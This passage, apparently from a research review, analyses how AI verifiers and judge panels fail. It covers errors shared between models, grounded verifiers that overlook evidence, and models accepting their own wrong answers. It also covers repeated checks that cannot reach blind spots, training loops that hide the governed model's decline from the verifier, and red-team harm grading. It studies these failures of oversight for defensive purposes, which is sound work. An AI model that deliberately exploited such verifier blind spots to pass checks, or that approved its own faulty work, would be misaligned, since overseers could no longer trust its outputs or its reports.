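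Mislabelled items inflate the measured correlation between judges' errors more when the judges are accurate. Suppose 2% of the labels in a yes-or-no dataset are wrong and two judges independently give the wrong answer to 5% of the questions. Whenever both judges answer a mislabelled item correctly, they are scored as sharing an error. The measured phi is then about 0.25, although the judges' real mistakes are independent. This could account for part of the 0.44 that Kohli found on RewardBench, where his panel agreed with 92.7% of the labels. Most of the shared errors reviewed in Li and colleagues' study, described earlier, involved unsupported labels.

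This problem is much less of a risk for Zhou and Lin, who altered supported claims and knew which number or name they had changed. Difficulty doesn't fully explain their results either. When they kept only the claims that GPT-4o could reject from memory, without a reference, the correlation barely fell for Number claims and rose slightly for Entity claims, so the three smaller judges still tended to miss the same claims.

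## What grounding adds, and what a grounded verifier still misses

A grounded verifier consists of evidence and a reader that compares the output with the evidence. Either part can share a blind spot with the panel. In Zhou and Lin's policy, the same three models serve as both panel and reader, so only the evidence can add independence.

Access to evidence can matter more than the choice of judge. In the company preprint *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges the same claims with and without the source document. Their measure averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Even the best judge without the source scored far below the worst judge with it, although the most expensive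 judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

One of their examples shows why a better judge can't make up for missing evidence. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had found did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them contained a price range per square foot.

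### What a trusted reference adds

In Zhou and Lin's tests on edited FEVER claims, giving the judges references eliminated false consensus. Among the false claims that GPT-4o could reject from memory, the average correlation between the judges' misses fell from about 0.39 to about zero in both families.

Those correlations near zero don't show that the judges became independent. The product of their miss rates was also zero, so at least one judge missed nothing, and phi is undefined for a judge that never errs. The references nearly eliminated the errors, which is better than making the errors independent, but too few remain to show whether the judges would still fail together on harder claims.

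The comparison was also very easy, because the reference normally contradicts the edited word directly. (There are exceptions. One claim gives Steve Jobs's birth date as October 28, 1955, and its reference gives that date as Bill Gates's. Two people can share a birthday, so the reference doesn't contradict the claim, but all three judges rejected it.)

SciFact is a harder test because its evidence comes from published research. One false claim is that a protein causes tumours to grow through a metabolic process, but the evidence shows that losing the protein makes tumours more likely. Zhou and Lin tested 190 contradicted claims, first with the sentences the benchmark's annotators marked as evidence and then with the full abstract.

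| | No reference | Marked sentences | Full abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted by all three judges | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama's miss rate | 23% | 7% | 6% |
| Qwen's miss rate | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemma's miss rate | 43% | 6% | 6% |
| Average correlation between misses | 0.312 | 0.247 | 0.108 |
| True claims accepted by the average judge | 59.8% | 73.7% | 79.1% |

Unanimous errors fell from ten to none mostly because each judge made fewer errors. With the marked sentences, Qwen missed only about two of the 190 claims, so all three judges could have shared at most about two misses, however similar they were. The remaining errors still overlapped. If Llama and Gemma had the average correlation of 0.247, they would share between three and four misses, compared with fewer than one if their errors were independent.

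### When the search finds poor evidence

In deployment, someone or something has to find the reference. Zhou and Lin tested this step on SciFact with a deliberately weak method, BM25, which ranks sentences by the words they share with the claim. It found any of the annotated evidence for only 30% of the false claims when it returned one sentence, and for 44% when it returned three.

The table shows how many of the 190 false and 190 true claims the policy accepted when the verifier checked every claim the panel had accepted.

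| Evidence given to the verifier | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None (panel alone) | 40 | 113 |
| Marked sentences | 5 | 91 |
| Full abstract | 3 | 96 |
| One sentence from BM25 | 3 | 56 |
| Three sentences from BM25 | 4 | 62 |

With BM25, false accepts stayed near 2%, about the same as with trusted evidence, but true accepts fell from 59.5% to about 30%. This is probably because the judges tended to answer "false" when the reference didn't address the claim, as they did with Steve Jobs's birthday, and the policy then rejected the claim. Zhou and Lin's prompt offers only two answers, "true" if the claim is consistent with the reference and "false" if it contradicts the reference, and neither fits when the reference is irrelevant.

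*LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia entries written by language models, guards against the same mistake. It uses a prompt that instructs the verifier not to treat a lack of evidence as refutation and adds a third verdict, "insufficient". A routed policy could respond to that verdict by searching again or asking a person, and so recover some of the true claims that it now loses.

Poor evidence therefore reduces coverage first when the reader rejects whatever it can't confirm. Rejecting so many claims explains only part of the low rate of false accepts, because with one sentence of evidence the BM25 verifier passed about half of the true claims it received but only three of the 40 false ones.

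Kumar and colleagues similarly found that replacing the source with a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the judge's false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

A grounded verifier is more likely to err when the evidence is close enough to the claim to seem decisive. In the preprint *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a fact-checker built on a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B. For 65 of their Wikipedia claims, the right verdict was "not enough information". They first used a small store of passages. It held nothing on the subject of 39 of these claims, and the system got only one of them wrong. For the other 26, the store held evidence about a related claim, and the system got 15 wrong.

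They then let the system search all of Wikipedia, where it could find pages on every subject. It got 51 of the 65 claims wrong, declaring 48 of those 51 supported or refuted. Only the wrong "supported" verdicts would be false accepts, but an operator can't assume that a larger collection of evidence makes the verifier more cautious. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) distinguishes whether the evidence settles a claim from whether the claim is true.

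Zhou and Lin's BM25 figures also allow a rough check of the third premise, that the verifier misses the panel's false accepts no more often than it misses other faults. With three retrieved sentences, the verifier accepted six of the 190 false claims, or 3.2%. Four of those six were among the 40 that the panel had also accepted, so the verifier missed 10% of the panel's false accepts. If the two had erred independently, they would have shared about 1.3 misses on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time.

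The premise probably failed here, though six errors are too few to be sure. BM25 had retrieved none of the annotated evidence for five of the six claims. Without useful evidence, the judges may have fallen back on their memory, which the panel had already relied on.

### Faults that the reference does not mention

A verifier with a correct reference did much worse than the panel on Zhou and Lin's self-contradictory claims, accepting 13.8% of the corrupted claims, compared with 1.3% for the panel. Suppose the true claim is that a bridge opened in 1932, and the corrupted version adds that construction began in 1935. The opening date matches the reference, which doesn't cover the construction.

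The panel's judges are prompted to decide whether the statement is factually correct and to consider its dates and numbers, so an impossible order of events is enough reason to answer "false". The verifier is prompted to decide whether the statement is fully consistent with the reference. Nothing in the reference contradicts the added date, so a judge that takes this question literally can answer "true".

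Over the full set, the grounded panel accepted 42 of the 300 corrupted claims and all 300 true ones. The same models could notice most of these contradictions, but they missed more of them when asked to compare the claim with a text.

The reference and the question changed together, so the experiment can't show which did more harm. Asking the verifier whether the reference supports every part of the claim might catch most of the 42, as might asking separately whether the claim contradicts itself. Zhou and Lin tested neither. Until someone does, giving the verifier only a veto is safer, because the panel still blocks the faults that the reference doesn't cover.

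This kind of fault could be common outside the experiment, because a summary can repeat its source accurately and add one invented detail. A reference that confirms most of a sentence may make the rest look confirmed too. The results fit this explanation, since the verifier accepted 14% of these corrupted claims but only 4.7% of the false SciFact claims for which BM25 found none of the evidence. But the two sets of claims also differ in other ways.

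An earlier version of Zhou and Lin's analysis reported that verifying every claim in this family produced no false accepts, because their simulation used the correct labels as the verifier's decisions. They corrected the paper after running the verifier on all 600 claims. A simulation that assumes a perfect verifier can't reveal where the verifier fails, so an operator should ask whether any reported verifier result came from running the verifier.

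### When the reader overlooks the evidence

A judge can also fail when it has the right evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues recorded which passages reached the judge. In their small stores, where the evidence was easy to find, the system's final verdicts included 62 errors on claims that had annotated evidence. In 56 of these cases, the judge had received all of that evidence. They had used these claims while developing the system, so the exact rates may not carry over to new claims.

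Most of these errors would reduce coverage, because in 33 of the 56 the system answered "not enough information" about a claim that the evidence supported or refuted. The judge itself gave that answer in 15 cases. In the other 18, the judge gave a definite verdict, but the system's automatic rules replaced it because the judge's reply did not meet their conditions.

Some of the errors the rules caught were more dangerous. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The judge read a passage that states the opposite and reasoned that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules caught this mismatch and four like it because the judge had to state separately whether each passage supported or refuted the claim. Zhou and Lin's verifier returns a single word, so its output can't be checked this way.

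Different judges also tend to have trouble with the same claims. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges from eight model families identical evidence for 215 claims labeled as supported or refuted. On 26 of the claims, at least seven of the ten judges concluded "not enough information". If the judges had reached that verdict independently at the same average rate, this would be expected on fewer than one claim. The researchers did not check whether the evidence in this test was complete, so the overlap could come from the evidence as well as from the judges.

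A more worrying failure occurs when a reader relies on its memory instead of the reference, because the panel relies on the same memory. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the reference answers to factual questions with different ones. For example, the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon might be replaced with another goalkeeper or an unrelated person. Each judge then graded two answers to each question, one that matched the new reference and one that matched the old.

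On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, which were often absurd, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.2% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 98.5% to 49.8% for GPT-4o. With plausible replacements, the two judges still scored 78.8% and 77.1%.

The judges' most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the new reference (a false reject). Half of the answers contradicted the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 50%. Llama scored 36.2%, so it must also have accepted at least 27.6% of the answers that contradicted the reference.

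The judges graded almost normally when the new reference agreed with what they already believed. They ignored the reference more often when it named someone famous, and less often when the question concerned a fact that changes quickly. This may help explain the perfect results on FEVER, where the judges probably had no firm beliefs about details such as a film's exact release date. A strongly held false belief would be harder for a reference to correct.

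Better instructions helped only a little. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not solve the problem, but GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points in the same test, so the choice of model can matter a lot. The references in these tests were deliberately wrong, and all the tasks were question answering, so the size of the effect in ordinary verification is unknown.

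*GroundedGEO* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI-generated search rankings, draws a similar practical lesson. Its judge recognized most supported claims but also accepted many unsupported ones, even though it had the evidence. Operators should therefore test the search and the judge separately, because better search results won't help if the judge doesn't use them.

### Running tests as evidence

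For computer programs, the evidence can come from running the code. A machine compares the program's result with the expected one, so no model has to judge the code by reading it. In one of Shu's examples, the task was to count the *n*-digit numbers that start or end with 1. Four of the seven judges rejected a program that used a short, correct formula. The program passed the tests, which do not depend on whether the formula looks convincing.

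Shu counts a program as correct if it passes the full set of tests. The signal runs a fifth of those tests, so its only possible error is to accept an incorrect program. An ordinary set of tests can also reject a correct program if one of the tests has a wrong expected result.

These one-sided errors make the signal look safer than it is. It was 87.6% accurate, but accepting every program would have been 80.4% accurate, and the signal passed about 63% of the faulty programs. When Shu varied the share of tests run from 2% to 80%, accuracy stayed between 87.4% and 88.7%. Even with 80% of the tests, more than half of the faulty programs passed.

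The tests run code and the judges read it, but the tests' errors correlated with the judges' errors (0.31) at least as much as the judges' errors correlated with one another (0.28). These correlations combine false accepts with false rejects, and the tests make only false accepts, so the correlations don't directly show how often a judge and the tests accept the same faulty program.

The error rates that Shu reports for each judge can be used to estimate the average phi in two cases. It would be about 0.14 if the tests and the judges missed faulty programs independently, and about 0.35 if every faulty program that a judge accepted also passed the tests. The actual figure of 0.31 is much closer to the second estimate. The tests seem to have caught mainly programs that the judges would have rejected anyway, perhaps because a program that fails an early test is often visibly wrong.

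On LiveCodeBench, a harder set of programming problems, the correlation between the tests and the judges was −0.04, while the judges' correlation with one another was 0.26. The first figure is very weak evidence of the independence an operator would want, because the tests were 99.3% accurate on 420 programs and so made only about three errors. That is too few to show much about which faults the tests and the judges both miss.

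Even a full set of tests can accept a wrong output if it defines success inaccurately. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robots, describes the same limit. A fixed rule takes few resources to apply and can give strong guarantees, but only if it represents the task accurately. A robot can leave every object in the required final position and still fail the task. In Shu's experiment, a program with a fault that none of the tests covers counts as correct, so the signal's error rate and its correlation with the judges don't reflect such faults.

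## When the verifier shares the governed model's blind spots

A deployed verifier checks outputs from one governed model, so its miss rate on that model's errors matters more than its miss rate on errors in general. If the verifier and the model share a blind spot, a verifier that did well on a mixed set of wrong outputs can do badly on the ones it has to check. This can happen even if the policy has no panel.

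### What the two can share

The overlap in blind spots is likely to be greatest when a model checks its own work, because a false belief that caused an error is still there during the check. Models from one family usually share much of their training data. Models from different companies also learn from overlapping text, so a misconception common on the web can reach all of them.

Shared blind spots can also come from inputs that the governed model and the verifier both receive while running, such as a web page that contains a mistake. If both follow instructions that leave out a safety requirement, neither will look for violations of it. A verifier that sees the conversation that led to an answer may follow the same faulty reasoning to the same conclusion.

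Sometimes the context keeps a model from noticing an error it could otherwise recognize. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites experiments by Ken Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors, but caught the same errors when these were presented as coming from outside. A new session might help such a model, but it would not help one that lacks the relevant fact.

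A verifier can have a high rate of false accepts without sharing the governed model's blind spots. Some verifiers are lenient and accept too many wrong outputs from every model. Others show self-preference, favouring their own outputs whether right or wrong, perhaps because the style is familiar. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by comparing how often a verifier accepts wrong outputs from itself and from other models, then doing the same for correct outputs.

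### Models checking their own mistakes

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, tested six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered questions from five public datasets and then judged its own answers in a new session, with the image but without the reference answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The reported accuracies imply that they accepted a little over 80% of their correct ones, so a model's approval was weak evidence that its answer was correct.

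General leniency could explain that result. The researchers therefore collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge all of them without being told which model had written each one. They analysed the 122,364 judgments with a mixed-effects model, which splits the log-odds of accepting a wrong answer into separate parts:

log-odds = verifier + generator + dataset + own answer + question and answer effects

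The verifier part measures how lenient a model is towards all generators, and the generator part measures how convincing a model's errors are to all verifiers. The question and answer effects account for items that are unusually easy to accept, including questions on which a particular verifier is lenient. The "own answer" part is the extra log-odds of acceptance when the verifier wrote the answer.

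This part was positive for all six models, multiplying the odds of acceptance by between 2.32 and 8.53. If a verifier had a 50% chance of accepting a given wrong answer from another model, the chance for its own answer would be 70% at the low end of that range and 90% at the high end.

A smaller experiment tested for self-preference by having the six models judge 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The last two columns of the table show how much more often, in percentage points, each verifier accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

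| Verifier | Odds ratio for own errors | Own wrong answers | Own correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | +14.0 | +13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | +36.0 | +10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | +5.8 | +12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | +13.0 | +14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | +18.7 | +4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | +18.1 | +8.1 |
| Average | | +17.6 | +10.5 |

On average, verifiers' preference for their own answers was 7.1 points stronger when those answers were wrong (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). Jin and colleagues conclude that general self-preference can't fully explain why models accept their own errors. The evidence for this is weak, since Gemma alone contributes more than half of the difference. Verifiers also accept most correct answers already, which limits how large a preference can appear on those answers. On the odds scale, which is less sensitive to this limit, four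 of the six verifiers had a slightly weaker preference for their own answers when these were wrong, and no single verifier's result was significant after correction.

A verifier that answers the question again and accepts whatever matches would favor its own answers in both columns, because they would match most often whether right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested how often a model repeats its errors by hiding 1,503 wrong answers and asking the question again. The new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it 76% of the time, contained a different or unresolved error 16%, and was correct only 8%. Much of what looks like self-preference may therefore be the model repeating its mistakes, which is just as dangerous for an operator.

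The same model can do somewhat better if it has to check something more specific. In the paper's method, MirageCheck, the model first produces a rival answer without seeing the original. It then writes a question about the image that would decide between the two, answers that question in a new session with both answers hidden, and picks the answer that this observation supports. MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers and about 62% of correct ones, while the best alternative accepted 58.9% and about 74%. A correct answer was 1.6 times as likely to pass as a wrong one with MirageCheck, compared with 1.3 times with the alternative. This is an improvement, but MirageCheck is still a poor safeguard because it accepts so many wrong answers.

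### Different models that err alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes. They measured similarity by how often two models chose the same option on multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracies would predict:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

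The expected agreement assumes that the models are independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right on 60% of four-option questions, they should give the same answer on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 3, or about 41%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is about 0.49. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also captures how confidently they agree.

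Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without reference answers. Models that resembled the judge got higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama had done better than the smaller Qwen model (51% against 41%).

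These marks combine correct and wrong answers, so they don't show directly how often a judge accepted a mistake it shared. The study is also correlational. Still, if two models are equally accurate and one gets a higher mark, the judge must have accepted more of its wrong answers, rejected fewer of its correct ones, or both.

Goel and colleagues also compared the errors of 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, a stronger verifier from another company could still miss many of a strong governed model's errors. Mislabelled questions inflate the measured overlap most for accurate models, so they may account for part of the trend. In the study described earlier, Peng, Qi and colleagues found less overlap among some of the strongest judges of 2026 when those judges were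 given the evidence.

### A reviewer from another company

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes four ways in which a reviewer can be independent of the model whose work it reviews:

- **Context:** it hasn't seen the conversation that produced the output.
- **Time:** it reviews the output once, with no memory of earlier reviews.
- **Structure:** it has no subordinate role that would encourage it to defer.
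- **Model:** it is a different model.

Song tested these with 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 and each containing five planted errors. The preprint reports F1 scores for 900 reviews. F1 combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

| Reviewer | F1 with the original request | F1 with the output only |
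|---|---|---|
| Claude, new session | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |

Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the original session and 21.7% on a second pass in that session. Only the second pass scored significantly lower than a review in a new session where Claude saw only the output. A new session also did little to change which errors Claude found, since findings from the new and original sessions overlapped about as much as findings from two reviews under the same conditions.

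Combining different models looked more promising. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 64. But a single review by GPT-5.4 also found 64, so much of the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer. Song could compare the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on 29 items. The mixed pair found 82 of the 145 errors in those items and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

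Pairing models from different companies reduced the overlap in misses but did not remove it. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If those misses had been independent, the two would have shared about 54, but they shared 65, which gives a phi of about 0.31.

The best reviewer also depended on the type of work. On tutorials, all six arrangements with another company's model scored higher than all four with Claude. On code, Claude's new-session review scored highest, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for the best GPT-5.4 arrangement. An operator who tested reviewers only on code could choose the wrong one for documents.

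This experiment is a weak test of blind spots shared with the governed model, because Claude planted the errors deliberately. Claude could describe each one as an error when writing it, which may not be true of its mistakes in ordinary work. A different model might help more with those. The data also have problems. Song excluded one run of Claude reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, and couldn't check the other Claude records against raw output. The automatic scoring matched findings against Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 new-session Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have undercounted what Claude found.

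### Why repeating the check stops helping

If one check misses some errors, an operator might run it several times and accept only outputs that pass every time. Han works out what this achieves when some errors are harder for the verifier to catch than others. Each wrong output has its own probability α of passing a check. Given α, the checks are independent, so the output passes all *k* checks with probability α<sup>*k*</sup>. The share of wrong outputs that pass all *k* is the average of α<sup>*k*</sup> over those outputs.

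If α, the probability that a wrong output passes a check, were 0.3 for every wrong output, 9% would pass two checks and 2.7% would pass three. But if α varies, the errors that pass the first check are mostly those with a high α, and they are likely to pass the next check as well. Each repetition then catches a smaller share of the remaining errors. If α is 1 for some errors, no number of repetitions will catch them.

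Suppose a governed model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. The verifier accepts all 900 correct outputs. It also accepts 20 of the wrong ones because they lie in a blind spot where it always accepts. It catches 95% of the other 80 and accepts the remaining 4. Of the 924 outputs it accepts, 24, or 2.6%, are wrong.

| Checks by the same verifier | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | Share predicted if checks were independent |
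|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 20.2 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 20.01 | 2.2% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 20.00 | 2.2% | 0.009% |

The share can't fall below 20/920, or about 2.2%. The last column shows the share an operator would expect if they assumed that each check had a 24% chance of missing any wrong output, which is the verifier's overall miss rate. After five checks, that estimate is too low by a factor of almost 250. The same limit applies to several verifiers from one family if they all have the same blind spot.

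Even when no error is certain to pass, repeating a check helps less than it would if the checks were independent. In one of Han's examples, half of the outputs are wrong, a check misses 30% of the wrong ones on average, and the results of two checks on the same wrong output have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of accepted outputs are wrong, compared with 0.24% if the checks were independent.

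A second source of evidence can catch errors that the first verifier always accepts. Suppose a second verifier checks outputs against a record that neither the governed model nor the first verifier used, and misses 30% of wrong outputs, whether or not they lie in the original blind spot. It is less accurate than the first verifier when used alone, but as a second check it reduces the 24 false accepts to about 7, or 0.8% of accepted outputs. Running the first verifier a thousand more times would still leave 20, because it accepts those errors every time.

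To help a verifier, new evidence has to bear on the point in dispute. Jin and colleagues asked five models to verify whether the centre of a marked region lay left or right of an image's midpoint, or above or below it. Without extra information, the models were correct in 48% of cases. Giving them the region's true position on the relevant axis raised this to 57%. When they were given its true position on the irrelevant axis instead, the figure was 44%.

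Extra checks can also make the accepted outputs less reliable. Suppose the verifier in the worked example rejects a random 5% of the remaining correct outputs at each check. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong falls from 2.7% after one check to 2.4% after two, then rises to 3.6% after ten. By then, the verifier has rejected 40% of the correct outputs but none of the 20 wrong ones in the blind spot.

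Han's results are mathematical, and the preprint tests them only on simulated data. The model also uses a single α for each wrong output, which suits repeated checks by one verifier better than checks by verifiers with different strengths.

### When accepted outputs become training data

A false accept can do more damage if the system learns from it. In the worked example, the 924 accepted outputs could be used to train the governed model. Only 24 are wrong, but 20 of those have faults in the verifier's blind spot, so the verifier never marks them as wrong. Training on these outputs would teach the model to repeat the faults.

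Even training only on corrections can make the verifier less useful. Suppose the training removes all 80 errors outside the blind spot and leaves the 20 inside it. The governed model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%. The verifier hasn't changed, but it used to catch 76% of the errors and now catches none. An operator who saw it reject nothing might conclude that the model no longer makes errors.

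Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, tried a loop of this kind on real models. A small Qwen2.5 model answered school maths problems, and GPT-4o-mini checked its answers without seeing the correct ones. A stronger model corrected the rejected answers, and the small model then trained on these corrections. The error rate of the delivered answers, as measured by the verifier, stayed at about 3% throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The training made the small model worse, probably because it concentrated on unusually hard examples, and this decline didn't show up in the verifier's measurements. Each result comes from a single training run.

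That loop left accepted answers out of the training data. Rajput and colleagues tested reusing them only in a simulation, where a simple classifier sorted inputs into ten classes and the verifier accepted everything in a blind region covering 70% of the inputs. Without training, 33% of delivered answers were wrong. Training on corrections alone lowered this to 25%, but training on both corrections and accepted answers lowered it only to 30%. With a perfect verifier, no delivered answers were wrong. The researchers built the blind region into the simulation, so the results show how reuse can preserve errors, but not how large the effect would be in a language model.

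Feeding a verifier's verdicts back to the model can entrench errors even without training. Jin and colleagues let their medical models revise each answer over five rounds, with each model verifying its own answers. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but accepted by the verifier, and at most 5.9% were correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck as the verifier, accuracy stayed at about 41%, so better verdicts prevented the decline but produced almost no net gain.

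Some training methods depend on a verifier's errors averaging out. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method, the model writes several answers to one question and the verifier gives each a reward. Training then favours answers with above-average rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a verifier's errors are independent, a larger group of answers gives a more reliable average. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured these errors in 24,998 groups of eight answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B to maths questions. The verifiers were simple programs that compared each final answer with the reference. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so by the effective-votes formula, eight answers gave about as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent answers would.

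Shared answer formats seem to be part of the reason. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. If a program can't recognize a correct answer in one form, it may reject every answer in the group written in that form. Xin notes that some questions are harder than others, which would produce a correlation even without shared formats.

The damage depends on which answers the verifier misjudges. If it wrongly accepts all eight answers in a group, their rewards are equal and none gets an advantage. If it accepts five answers with a hidden fault and rejects three correct ones, training favours the fault. Xin recalculated the advantages with four versions of the checking program, without doing a training run. Between any two versions, at most 0.83% of groups had an answer that moved from above average to below average or the reverse.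 This shows only that the versions rarely differed in this way, since all four could make the same mistake.

Differences between models can also make training more effective. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

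### When a different verifier is worse

A verifier that shares few blind spots with the governed model can still be a bad choice if it misses too many errors. Rajput and colleagues had three OpenAI models check a Qwen model's answers to hard maths problems, so every verifier came from a different company. GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini accepted between 5% and 9%. Song's results weakly support the same point. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest outside reviewer, scored slightly below Claude reviewing its own work in a new session when both saw only the output, but the difference was not significant.

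A verifier can also miss a larger share of errors when the operator upgrades the governed model. On the school maths problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest Qwen model and 55% of those from one 28 times as large. Larger models make fewer errors, but their errors tend to be more convincing or to come from harder questions.

The stronger verifiers also rejected correct answers. Only 39% of the answers to the hard problems were wrong, but GPT-4.1 rejected 46%, including roughly 15% of the correct ones. In the cascade, each rejection sends the question to an expensive model, so the operator would pay for that model on nearly half of these problems.

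A weaker but more independent verifier can be worth adding to the existing one even if it would be a poor replacement. In the worked example, the existing verifier accepts 24 of the 100 wrong outputs. Suppose an alternative accepts 42 of them, spread evenly over all kinds of fault. Replacing the existing verifier with it would raise the share of accepted outputs that are wrong from 2.6% to 4.5%. Adding it as a second check with a veto would lower the share to 1.1%, because it would catch more than half of the outputs in the blind spot.

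If the alternative also rejects 15% of correct outputs, the second check discards 135 correct outputs to stop about 14 wrong ones. That may be worthwhile for medication orders but not for film dates.

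## Routing when the verdict is about harm

A judge can check a film's release date against a trusted source, but it usually has no such reference for deciding whether an answer is harmful. It has to apply a written policy instead, and careful readers can interpret the same policy differently.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, in which researchers try to get a model to produce harmful outputs. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the grading model.

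Researchers gave eight automated evaluators the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The evaluators counted between 1.9% and 7.7% of a model's responses as harmful. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and counted 4.2% as harmful for one model and 5.0% for the other. One model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two evaluators flagged the story as violent, and two others passed it as parody.

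The hand labels also depended on interpretation. Under the guideline, instructions for making a weapon counted as harmful even if they wouldn't work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm. Another annotator could reasonably draw either line elsewhere, so these labels are a weaker standard than Zhou and Lin's altered dates.

### What can ground the verdict

A verdict about harm depends on what the system did and whether the policy forbids it. Evidence can often establish what the system did. A log shows whether an agent sent a file outside the company, and the final state of a database shows whether the agent deleted a table. If the policy contains an explicit rule, such as a ban on deleting customer records, the same evidence also establishes whether the policy forbids the action.

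*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests software agents this way. Each of its 155 cases has its own short program that searches the files and logs an agent leaves behind for one specific kind of unsafe behaviour, such as private content in a finished document, so no model has to decide whether the run looks safe. Because a program can still check for the wrong thing, three experts reviewed every case. Two language models also checked whether each program tested for the harm described in its case; one approved 87% of the programs and the other 95%. An agent that does some other kind of damage still passes, and the researchers say the method is less suited to diffuse failures.

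People or models can also write down the relevant evidence in advance. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images. For each of 1,181 scenarios, GPT-5.4 recorded the words and visual details that make a request safe or unsafe, along with the right kind of response. It then graded each answer against this record without seeing the image. It agreed with human annotators on the safety decision in 92.5% of 200 cases. But if GPT-5.4 overlooked a hazard while writing the record, it was likely to overlook it again when grading.

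Evidence can't settle a verdict that depends on a word such as "irresponsible". A verifier can confirm what financial advice a model gave and whether the figures were right, but someone still has to decide whether the advice was irresponsible. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges were generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit content such as violence. Judges often gave contrasting verdicts on the same input.

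### Rare violations and unequal errors

Researchers often test safety judges on samples with a much higher share of harmful outputs than a deployed system would produce. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a majority vote of three open models agreed with human labels about 94% of the time, on samples of 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language.

Suppose a panel is right about 94% of harmful outputs and 94% of harmless ones, and one output in 100 is harmful. Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags 94 harmful and 594 harmless ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct. It accepts the other 9,312, six of which are harmful.

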